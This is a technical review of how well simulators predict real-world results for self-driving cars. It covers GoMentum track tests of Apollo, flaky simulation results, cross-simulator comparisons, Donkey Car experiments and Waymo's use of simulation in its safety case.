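Making a scanned mesh takes far less manual work than placing the 31,000 objects in DrivIng's replica by hand. Unlike Gaussian splats, a mesh also has solid surfaces for lidar beams and tyres to hit. But a scanned tree or sign is part of one large surface, so a tester can't simply move it, and the recorded shadows usually stay in the scene, as they do with splats.

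### A pedestrian with three settings

In the test, the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, stops in the road and then walks on. The pedestrian always walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second. Three values vary:

- the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian setting off, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping, from 4 to 7 m
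- the length of the pause, from 1 to 3 seconds

The team wrote this description in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements. They had planned to start the pedestrian moving when the car came within a set distance, but the track's equipment for moving a dummy did not support that, so they used a time delay instead.

A run counts as safe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 m apart at every moment. The program records a margin *ρ*:

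*ρ* = (smallest distance during the run) − 2.5 m

A negative margin means an unsafe run, and a small positive one means a near miss. The rule is stricter at the side of the car than at the front, because the car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but 0.95 m from its side. At the limit, the pedestrian's centre is 40 cm from the bumper if they are in front of the car and 1.55 m from the door if they are beside it.

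### From 1,294 simulated tests to 23 track runs

A second program, VerifAI, drew random values for the three settings and ran each test in LGSVL, with the driving stack Apollo controlling the car. About 26 of the 1,294 tests (2%) were unsafe. Seven random tests would have had a 13% chance of including at least one unsafe result (1 − 0.98⁷). The 2% depends on the ranges the team chose, so it is not the share of real pedestrians the car would endanger.

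Most of the unsafe tests formed a cluster in which the pedestrian set off early and stopped after a short walk. Other unsafe tests had long delays that the track equipment could not easily reproduce, so the team left them out. The team chose seven tests: two unsafe, three marginal (safe, but with settings close to those of unsafe tests), and two safe with only safe tests around them.

At the track, Apollo 3.5 drove a Lincoln MKZ with a 128-beam lidar. When a countdown ended, a person started a motor by hand, and the motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a small platform. Starting the motor half a second late left the dummy 50 cm behind its planned position. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. The time and labor such tests require are one reason some researchers use small cars such as the Donkey Car.

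| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
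| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs the simulator predicted to be unsafe were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the fifteen it predicted to be safe were safe. The simulated and real distances matched much less well. In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated car had, but one of the two safest tests came within 29 cm of the limit.

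The centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.06 m of each other in the run with the collision, but within 1.58 m in a run without one. In the run without a collision, the pedestrian was probably beside the car, where the rule allows the centres to be closer.

### What five out of eight can support

Five out of eight is 62.5%, but eight runs leave a wide range of possible true rates. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives the 95% interval for an observed share *p* of *n* runs as

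(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *p* = 0.625 and *n* = 8, the interval is 0.584 ± 0.279, or 31% to 86%. For the 14 safe runs out of 15, it is 70% to 99%. Three of the eight simulated failures were false alarms, and one of the fifteen simulated passes was false confidence. The true rate of false confidence could be as high as 30%.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs, but the eight runs repeat only two tests. Both tests also come from the same cluster, so the result is not evidence about the unsafe tests with long delays.

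The simulation results still helped predict what happened on the track. If they had been unrelated to the track outcomes, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight would have been less than 1%. A team limited to 25 track runs would do much better choosing them this way than at random. Using the safe results to skip track tests would require stronger evidence, since one of the marginal tests produced a near miss.

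### Comparing the paths

A simulated run and a track run can receive the same verdict even if the car drove very differently in each. Fremont and colleagues therefore took four track runs with accurate position logs, extracted the actual pedestrian timings, and used them to simulate each run again five times. This removed the timing error caused by starting the pedestrian dummy by hand. They then used two measures to compare the simulated and real paths.

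The Skorokhod distance describes the worst moment. It matches each moment *t* of one path *x* with a moment *r*(*t*) of the other path *y*, without changing the order of events. Both the time shift and the gap in position count:

distance = smallest possible value, over all matchings *r*, of max( largest |*r*(*t*) − *t*| , largest ‖*x*(*t*) − *y*(*r*(*t*))‖ )

Time is in seconds and position in metres, so the distance is 1 both for identical paths 1 second apart and for paths that differ by 1 m at a single point. Dynamic time warping (DTW) also matches points in order, but the version used here averages the differences along the path. A 1 m deviation at one point hardly changes the DTW value, while a constant 1 m deviation gives a value of 1.

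| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | DTW, track to simulation | DTW, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Unsafe 1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| Unsafe 1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

(The label "S3" is the paper's own, although none of the seven tests has that name.)

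On average, the real and simulated cars were about a metre apart, but their largest difference, measured by the Skorokhod distance, was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. An upper bound on this distance would let engineers transfer a safety guarantee from simulation to the road. With a bound of 5, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 m from the pedestrian to guarantee 2.5 m in reality, and more if the pedestrian's path could differ too. In all seven simulated tests, the car came within 6 m of the pedestrian. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their replica is not accurate enough for such guarantees.

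The team found some of the causes. Apollo would not start from the real car's exact starting position in the replica, so they had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model driving slightly uphill. If so, the fault was in the vehicle model rather than the mesh, which included the shape of the road.

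### Why the real car failed

The team replayed the track recordings in Apollo's viewer to find out what went wrong in the six unsafe runs. They describe the causes they proposed as hypotheses.

In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car had braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road, and finally hit it. In another run, Apollo detected the pedestrian but predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it drove on. In the remaining four runs, the planner kept switching between letting the pedestrian pass and going first.

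Only one of the six failures was therefore a perception failure, and it involved lidar. The car had three cameras, but Apollo used lidar data to detect obstacles, so the photographs on the mesh probably had little effect on the pedestrian results. The study is weak evidence about how a camera-based car would respond to the same replica, and no evidence about painted patterns, which a lidar-based obstacle detector would mostly ignore.

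The diagnosis also covers only the track runs, so a simulated run and its track counterpart may both have been unsafe for different reasons. For example, the planner may have hesitated in simulation, while the lidar network missed the dummy on the track. Fixing the simulated fault would then leave the real one in place. To rule this out, the team would have had to replay the simulated runs in the same viewer and compare the causes.

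### When the same simulation gives different results

The five simulations had identical settings but differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on the Skorokhod measure. Rong and colleagues designed LGSVL's physics to be repeatable, so Fremont and colleagues attribute the variation to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Apollo, describes how this can happen. It found that Apollo's planner always produces the same plan from the same input. However, localisation, perception and prediction run at their own rates, and the planner uses the latest messages it has received from them. If a prediction arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner works from the previous one. Its plan changes slightly, the car moves slightly differently, and every later message differs too.

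Huai and colleagues used eight published test generators to create 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, 658 of which ended in a collision. They ran each scenario nine more times. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 of the 658 (72%) occurred in every rerun. In one scenario, the car cut in front of a vehicle waiting at a traffic light and hit it in 4 of 20 simulations. At that rate, a tester who ran the scenario ten times would still miss the fault 11% of the time.

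Their remedy is to record the messages during a failed run, reconstruct what the planner received at each step, and feed it the same input again. This reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions. A developer can use this method to check whether a repair changes the plan, but not whether the repaired car would drive safely.

Game engines also add variation. They compute physics and graphics on many processor threads at once, and the threads can finish in a different order from run to run. The order can affect the result because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such an error is harmless by itself, but it can grow when one car's position influences another's.

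In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested whether CARLA gives the same results when a test is repeated. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes through a T-junction and ran each test 1,000 times, using a fixed time step and varying how much other work the computer was doing. They computed the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs at every moment and reported the largest value. They set 1 cm as the limit for useful tests.

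| Scene | Largest deviation, all runs | Largest deviation before any collision, computer at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost zero | almost zero |

Chance and colleagues advise ending a test at the first collision and keeping the computer's load below 75%. A company that runs many simulations in parallel on its servers to save money may therefore get less repeatable results. Rare deviations are also easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and the other three differed by about 10 cm or more. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

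### From a few centimetres to a different verdict

The cars in that study followed fixed routes. In a closed-loop test, small deviations can grow and change the outcome. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a camera-and-lidar driving model ten times through each of 220 short CARLA routes. On 96 routes (43.6%), the number of violations changed from run to run. Software engineers call such tests flaky. The 43.6% figure replaces the "over 31%" that the same researchers reported in 2025.

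In one scenario, a car from the next lane cut in front of the ego vehicle. In some runs the car pulled ahead first and caused a severe crash, and in others it stayed behind and caused a minor one from which the ego vehicle recovered. Ten runs produced six outcomes. In 217 of the 220 routes, two runs differed within the first three sets of sensor data, so most of the variation began when CARLA set up the scene.

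The 43.6% overstates how often a test switches between pass and fail, because Osikowicz and colleagues count a route as flaky if the car hits one vehicle in one run and two in another, even though it fails both times. The number of ignored stop signs never changed between runs and the number of ignored red lights rarely did, while collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly varied most. A CARLA test of whether a car stops at a sign is therefore much more repeatable than a test of whether it avoids a car that cuts in.

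In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the driving software and scenarios were also different, so the comparison doesn't show which simulator is less flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and describes discarding them. Discarding flaky tests keeps a dataset clean, but it is a poor habit in safety testing, because testers want to find scenarios that end in a crash even one time in five.

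Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish this variation from the reality gap, although it makes the gap harder to measure. On the GoMentum track, the "Unsafe 1" test was unsafe in two of four runs. If its true failure rate is 50%, the test would also fail half the time in a perfect simulator, and one simulated run would agree with one track run only 50% of the time. Some of the three "false alarms" may therefore be due to chance rather than simulator error. Fremont and colleagues list one simulated result for each of the seven tests. Running each simulation 20 times would have given a failure rate to compare with the track. Fremont and colleagues suggest that tests with little variation in simulation are more likely to repeat on the track.

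### One warning system in two simulators

Testing in a second simulator can reveal some of the errors that the first makes every time, which repeating a test in the first would miss. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The system warns the driver if it detects a pedestrian in an area in front of the car, but does not brake.

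In the deliberately simple scene, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five values varied: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and position in two dimensions. Borg and colleagues used a genetic algorithm because random sampling, the method used at GoMentum, would have spent most runs on harmless combinations. The algorithm runs a small group of scenarios, keeps those in which the car and pedestrian come closest in distance and time, mixes their values, adds random changes and repeats. Forty searches of 150 minutes in each simulator produced 400 scenarios per simulator, all of which ended in a collision or a near miss. Because the algorithm searched for such encounters, the results can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

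A scenario counted as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. The totals were 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

| Unsafe scenarios found in | Rerun in | Still unsafe | Pedestrian detected | No longer a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

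Two thirds of the failures found in PreScan disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, while only a tenth of those found in Pro-SiVIC disappeared in PreScan. Another 38 scenarios were safe in PreScan but unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In each disagreement, at least one simulator must have given the wrong result for the real system, but the study cannot determine which because nobody ran the scenarios on a real road.

Some differences between the simulators were visible. PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who moved like a sprinter, with mountains behind her. But most of the failures that vanished did so because of differences in movement, as the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. The simulators' results also suggested different explanations for the failures. PreScan's pointed to car speeds above 68 km/h, while Pro-SiVIC's pointed mainly to the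 pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding common to both was that the system failed in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more.

The choice of measurement affected how well the simulators agreed. The pedestrian's distance from the warning area differed by no more than about 1 m in nearly nine out of ten reruns. The time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in about half of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios rerun in PreScan. Borg and colleagues recommend measures that depend as little as possible on the simulator's sensor models. The distance rule at GoMentum fits this recommendation because LGSVL supplies the true positions of the car and the pedestrian.

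They also recommend running tests in several simulators and relying mainly on the results that agree. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for lane keeping. Two general-purpose simulators together predicted a driving model's failures better than either did alone, although the study compared the predictions with a digital twin, not a real car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies the same idea to flaky tests, since a result that two simulators agree on should be less likely to come from a quirk of one.

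Two simulators can still share a mistake, such as lane paint that is too clean in both. An engineer with time to investigate only 78 of 229 failures can sensibly choose the 78 that occur in both simulators. But a company that wants to claim its car is safe should count a failure in either simulator until a track test rules it out, because a real pedestrian might still cause the other 151.

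## Donkey Car: the same tests on a small real car and its simulated copy

Repeating seven simulated tests at GoMentum Station took eight people a day, and the track runs were too few to measure how often the simulator was right. Hundreds of matched closed-loop runs require a cheaper car. Many researchers use the Donkey Car, an open-source kit for building a 1:16-scale self-driving radio-controlled car. Unlike several rival kits, it includes a Unity simulator with a copy of the car. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) puts the price of the car and a track at about $500. Researchers can also let the car fail repeatedly, because it endangers nobody when it leaves the road.

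### One track and its copy

Stocco and colleagues used an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. They laid a high-resolution photograph of it on the floor of a Unity scene, so the copy has the same shape and colours. They also matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one's. The car drove at no more than 5 km/h, without traffic, so it failed only by leaving the road.

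The study tested three end-to-end models, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, training each once on 30 hand-driven laps of the real track and once on 30 laps of the simulated copy. It therefore compares two networks of the same design, each in the environment it was trained in. It does not test how a network trained on real images behaves in a simulator, which is what most companies need to know.

The real car can't measure its position in the lane, so the team trained another network to estimate it from the camera image. The training images came from the simulator, which provides the true position, and CycleGAN made them look like photographs. The estimates were off by 2.3 cm on average, or 4% of the track's width.

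All six driving networks completed 50 laps without leaving the road. Steering angles did not differ significantly between the real and virtual tracks, but the cars' positions in the lane did for all three designs, so comparing only steering angles would have missed the reality gap. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, which the team attributes to noisier images and to the delay before the wheels respond.

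### Corrupted images on both tracks

The team then altered the camera images while the car drove, using 19 effects at five strengths each. Each network drove one lap per setting with the real car and one in simulation, which gives 285 laps in each. The table shows the number of laps in which the car never left the road.

| Effect | Laps in each world | Clean laps, simulated | Clean laps, real |
|---|---|---|---|
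| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Fog, frost, snow, rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Changed brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

Failures occurred in similar shares of simulated and real laps, 69% and 72%, but there were large differences between effects. Changed brightness and blur were much more dangerous on the real track. Failures there were also more serious: the car left the road for good in 191 laps, compared with 152 in the simulator.

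Stocco and colleagues scored each lap from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for losing the road in the first fifth of the track. The real and simulated laps got the same score for 58% of the settings. The real lap was worse for 27%, and the simulated lap was worse for 15%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because there was only one lap per setting.

### Adversarial images

The team also tried 12 versions of a white-box attack on each network. A program uses the network's training images to compute one faint image that pushes the steering in a chosen direction. It then adds that image to every camera frame, either for the whole lap or only near bends.

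| Network | Attacks that put the simulated car off the road | Attacks that put the real car off the road |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Attacks succeeded 32 times out of 36 in the simulator and 22 times on the real car, and none did more damage in reality than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suspect that the simulator's clean, regular pixels are easier to attack. They conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone.

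That conclusion is too strong. Even if the 36 attacks were independent, the true share that does more damage in reality could be as high as 8%, and they are not independent because they involve three network designs on one track. The team also computed a separate attack image for each network, so no image optimised in the simulator was tested on the real car. The results show how well one attack method works in simulation and in reality, but not whether a particular pattern transfers from one to the other.

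The attack image also never passed through a lens, and an attacker would need access to the car's computer to add it, so the result is weak evidence about printed patterns. Still, its direction agrees with tests of commercial cars, where attacks on traffic signs succeeded far less often than they did against research models.

### Using the simulator to choose real tests

Simulation alone was not enough to decide which settings were safe. The real car failed in 25 of the 86 analyzed laps that the simulated car completed cleanly, a false-confidence rate of 29%.

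Stocco and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty in the simulated runs as a possible warning sign. They fed each image to the network 64 times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measured how much the steering angles varied. More variation means more uncertainty. They proposed repeating on the real track only the laps with above-median uncertainty.

This rule selects 42 of the 86 laps, including 21 of the 25 real failures. A random choice of 42 laps would include about 12. The network's uncertainty in simulation therefore predicted real failures fairly well, but the car's position in the lane did not.

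The team reports 5% missed failures, because 4 of the 86 laps were serious failures that the rule skipped. But those four are 16% of all real failures and 9% of the laps the rule skipped. The team also estimates that the rule saves 13 hours, but skipping 44 tests at the stated five minutes each saves less than four.

*Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, by Buitenweg and Liem, tested whether a second simulator could predict how driving models would perform on a real vehicle. They trained the models in CARLA, tested them in a simpler simulator and then ran them on a Duckiebot, a small camera-guided robot. The simpler simulator gave a rough estimate of real performance but was not reliable enough to replace real tests.

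### Four kinds of test side by side

The 2021 study shows that simulated and real results differ, but it cannot separate the effect of the images from the effect of the car's motion. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated the two effects by running the same courses as software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests.

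The Donkey Car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 m. Infrared cameras around the room located the car 100 times a second, to within a millimetre. The tests covered two driving systems. One was a DAVE-2 network trained on nearly 180,000 images from real laps, and the same network drove in all four kinds of test. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles with the depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it.

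The easy course had two obstacles on straight sections, and the hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. The table gives the share of runs in which the car left the road or hit an obstacle.

| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
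|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, pure simulation gave five false alarms for the end-to-end model and false confidence in the modular system. In the new room, it passed an end-to-end model that failed every real run. Mixed reality had the same number of failures as the real car in every row. The match for the modular system on the hard course is partly luck, since a system that fails 4 times in 8 could have a true failure rate from 22% to 78%. For the same reason, the 2 failures in 8 for vehicle-in-the-loop are not clearly different from the real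 result.

The team also compared the paths using the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end model on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 m in pure simulation, 3.55 m in vehicle-in-the-loop tests and 0.30 m in mixed reality, on a track only 4 m across.

### Images mattered more than motion

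To measure errors in motion, the team recorded the commands sent to the real car and replayed them in the simulator. The simulated car turned with a radius of about 0.98 m in both directions. The real car's radius averaged 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left, so it steered unevenly and the copy did not. When told to drive straight, the simulated car went 30% further than the real one. (The paper also gives it a 70% lower average speed over the same three seconds, and the two figures do not fit together.)

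In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car does the driving, and nearly all of these errors disappeared. But the end-to-end model still failed all five runs on the hard course. Its failures stopped only when the team also replaced the rendered images with real ones containing virtual obstacles, so the rendered images caused this model's false alarms.

For the modular system, the team skipped perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car's failures on the hard course fell from 4 out of 8 to none, and the simulated car again had none. The distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The real failures came from late or wrong detections, which the simulator's perfect depth data had hidden.

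Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that differences in perception affected behaviour more than differences in motion. They add that their simulator is not fully photorealistic, which may have made the perception gap larger than it would be in a commercial simulator.

### How mixed reality adds an obstacle

In the mixed-reality tests, the car drove on a real track and only the obstacles were virtual. The program handles each camera frame like this:

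1. The infrared cameras report the real car's position and heading, and the simulator puts the virtual car in the same place.
2. Unity renders the obstacle alone, with a transparent background.
3. The program lays this picture over the live camera image, which stays visible wherever the picture is transparent.
4. For the depth sensor, it keeps the smaller of the real and virtual distances at each pixel, so a near object hides a far one.
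5. The driving system processes the combined data and steers the real car, whose new position starts the next round.

The camera step does not compare distances, so a virtual box behind a real one would be hidden in the depth data but drawn in front of it in the camera image.

The combined images were much closer to real ones than the rendered images were. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.21 for the rendered images and 0.93 for the combined ones. The second score is inflated because most of each combined image is the real photograph. A stricter check compares the outline of the virtual obstacle with that of a real one in the same place. For a single obstacle, the outlines overlapped by 81% at 40 cm away and 68% at 160 cm. With two obstacles placed to the sides, the overlap fell from 75% to 29% over the same distances.

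The same delay puts the virtual obstacle further out of place in a faster car. If the obstacle is one camera frame (50 milliseconds) behind, it is 3 cm out of place at 0.6 metres per second, a typical speed in these tests, and would be 69 cm out of place at 50 km/h.

Mixed reality is less suited to testing attack patterns because, although the background is real, the pattern's colours come from a renderer instead of ink under real light. In the earlier experiment with a toy-sized car, patterns inserted into live video worked much better than the same patterns shown on a physical monitor.

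### What 235 studies measure

The Donkey Car team of 2025 measured sensor data, motion, driving behaviour and failures in one set of experiments. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in October 2026, 61 report more than one of these four kinds of measure, and only three report all four. Of the 179 studies (76%) that try to reduce the reality gap, fifteen do not substantively evaluate their method.

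None of the 235 focuses on localisation as the part of the gap to study, though seven include estimating the car's position among their research targets. Another 84 concentrate on perception alone. The 2025 Donkey Car tests also left localisation out. The modular system received its position from the infrared cameras, so it did not have to estimate it.

These counts measure only where published research has concentrated, so they can't establish that localisation errors are small or that the 179 attempts to reduce the gap worked. Related papers may also reuse the same method or simulator, so 84 papers on perception are not 84 independent pieces of evidence.

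The search also limits what the counts can show. It covered peer-reviewed papers in English since 2018, from one database, and required words about testing, automated driving and the relationship between simulation and reality in the title, abstract or keywords. It would miss a paper on localisation that used other terms, as well as a company's internal tests. Three reviewers agreed well when they classified the same ten papers, but they split most of the screening, so a second person did not check every decision.

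### Whether a small car can stand in for a full-size one

Nine of the 235 studies used small vehicles or robots, but only one investigated whether such a vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size car. Reviews of small-car research do not answer this question either. Xie, Ramezani and Levinson (2024), in *Reduced-Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research*, covered 134 studies and listed transferring algorithms to real vehicles as future work. *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (2024), another survey, describes the goal of these platforms as research on the small cars themselves rather than transfer to full-size ones.

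The most direct support comes from Petrović's master's thesis, *Small-scale cars for autonomous driving research* (2023), which compared the Donkey Car's perception, mapping, planning and end-to-end driving with experiments on full-size cars. Petrović, who also co-wrote the one study of suitability in the review, judged that small cars can support such research at an acceptable level. But a small car that is good enough for trying out an algorithm may not fail in the same situations as a full-size car.

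The small car can be expected to behave differently from a full-size one, because no single speed matches both the effect of software delay and the grip needed in bends. At 5 km/h, a 1:16 car covers its own length as quickly as a full-size car does at about 80 km/h, so a delay in the software matters as much as it would at highway speed. But in a bend scaled down by the same factor, it needs only as much grip as a full-size car at 20 km/h, because sideways acceleration is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the radius.

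Small race cars also differ from real ones in ways that include top speed, acceleration, sensors, computers and chassis stiffness, according to *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing. *A Small-Scale Robot for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a one-sixth-scale car that behaves more like a full-size car than the more common one-tenth-scale model does. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of test platforms, notes that full-size cars also pass commands through several controllers and data networks.

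The finding that motion mattered less than images is therefore the least likely to hold for a full-size car, especially in hard braking or fast bends. At GoMentum Station, most of the full-size car's failures came from its planner rather than from perception, but that car detected obstacles by lidar, so its results are weak evidence about cameras.

The Cam2Sim test in Munich is closer to the Donkey Car experiments, because a DAVE-2 network steered a full-size car from camera images. Rendered images also caused false alarms in that test, and these disappeared with more realistic images. The car drove at only 20 km/h, so it is unclear whether the result holds at higher speeds.

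Repeating the 2021 corruption tests with a full-size car would be a more direct check. The program changes only the images the network receives, so a team could run the tests on an empty track with a safety driver at the wheel. At five minutes a lap, the 285 real laps would take about 24 hours on the track.

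## Waymo: simulation in a robotaxi company's safety case

A company that carries passengers cannot stage crashes on the road to find out whether its software would prevent them, as researchers can with a Donkey Car, so it has to simulate them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reports that they had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026. At the rate RAND used for human drivers, about two deaths would be expected over that distance, too few for a meaningful comparison between Waymo's death rate and theirs.

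Waymo relies partly on simulation for its safety case, the argument and evidence that its system is safe enough to use. It replays altered versions of recorded drives, runs scripted conflicts, reconstructs real crashes and, most recently, generates scenes with a neural network.

### Replayed drives and scripted conflicts

When a safety driver takes over during a test, nobody sees what the software would have done next, so Waymo's engineers continue the recorded drive in simulation with the software still in control. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), if the simulated car's new path crosses another road user's path, a model of human braking and swerving replaces that road user's recorded movements. This avoids false collisions like the rear-end one in DriveE2E.

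Waymo counted 47 contacts between its cars and other road users or objects over 6.1 million miles in 2019. Eighteen were real and 29 occurred only in simulation, so most of the count depends on how well Waymo models human reactions.

Waymo also keeps a collection of thousands of conflicts for testing, such as a car turning left across the robotaxi's path. They come from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and its engineers' knowledge of the system. Waymo (2022) describes using such tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, before it removed the safety driver and for every assessment of new software since.

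### Generated streets

In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data for Waymo's own sensors.

A replica in a game engine stores the shape and position of every kerb and sign. The World Model instead generates sensor data from learned patterns. Engineers can steer the car, set the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or type a description of the weather or the whole scene. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and an elephant.

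The World Model can also fill in views away from the recorded path that a splat reconstruction lacks. Waymo reports good realism on new routes but gives no measurements.

A tester can check a replica's lane line against the real one, but can't check a generated elephant this way because no real elephant was on that street. The World Model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, which Waymo considers its most factual method, but the model must still generate the lidar data and everything outside the dashcam's view.

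Generated scenes are therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the car drives at the elephant, engineers have a fault to investigate, but if it stops, they still don't know whether its real sensors would have recorded the animal the same way.

### The human standard

Waymo tests its software in simulated conflicts by comparing it with a model of a human driver in the same conflict. Requiring the software to avoid every crash would be too strict, because a car waiting at a red light can't avoid being hit from behind. In 2022 Waymo introduced the NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo (2022) notes that an average driver is not always so attentive.

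According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), NIEON's response time is a straight-line function:

response time = *a* + *b* · ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is the time from the first sign of a conflict until the danger is clear. A larger *a* means a slower human driver, which is easier for the software to match. Waymo uses a larger *a* for conflicts with vehicles than for those with pedestrians and cyclists, so its software has to match a quicker human when an unprotected pedestrian or cyclist is at risk.

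NIEON covers only the reaction to a conflict that has already begun, and people have to mark the start and end of the ramp-up by hand. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) presented a successor called ReD, for Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. It also models how a driver anticipates trouble and chooses between braking and swerving. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research model behind it, which repeats these steps:

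1. The model estimates another car's distance and speed from its apparent size and how fast that size grows. It cannot perceive very slow growth, so it notices a distant car's braking late.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car. Paths that follow traffic rules are more likely, until the other car starts to break the rules.
3. It calculates how badly its current plan fits these futures. This mismatch, called surprise, accumulates over time.
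4. When the total reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans. It prefers those that avoid a collision or soften it, keep the car in its lane and avoid harsh movements.
5. It carries out the first action of the chosen plan. Moving the foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

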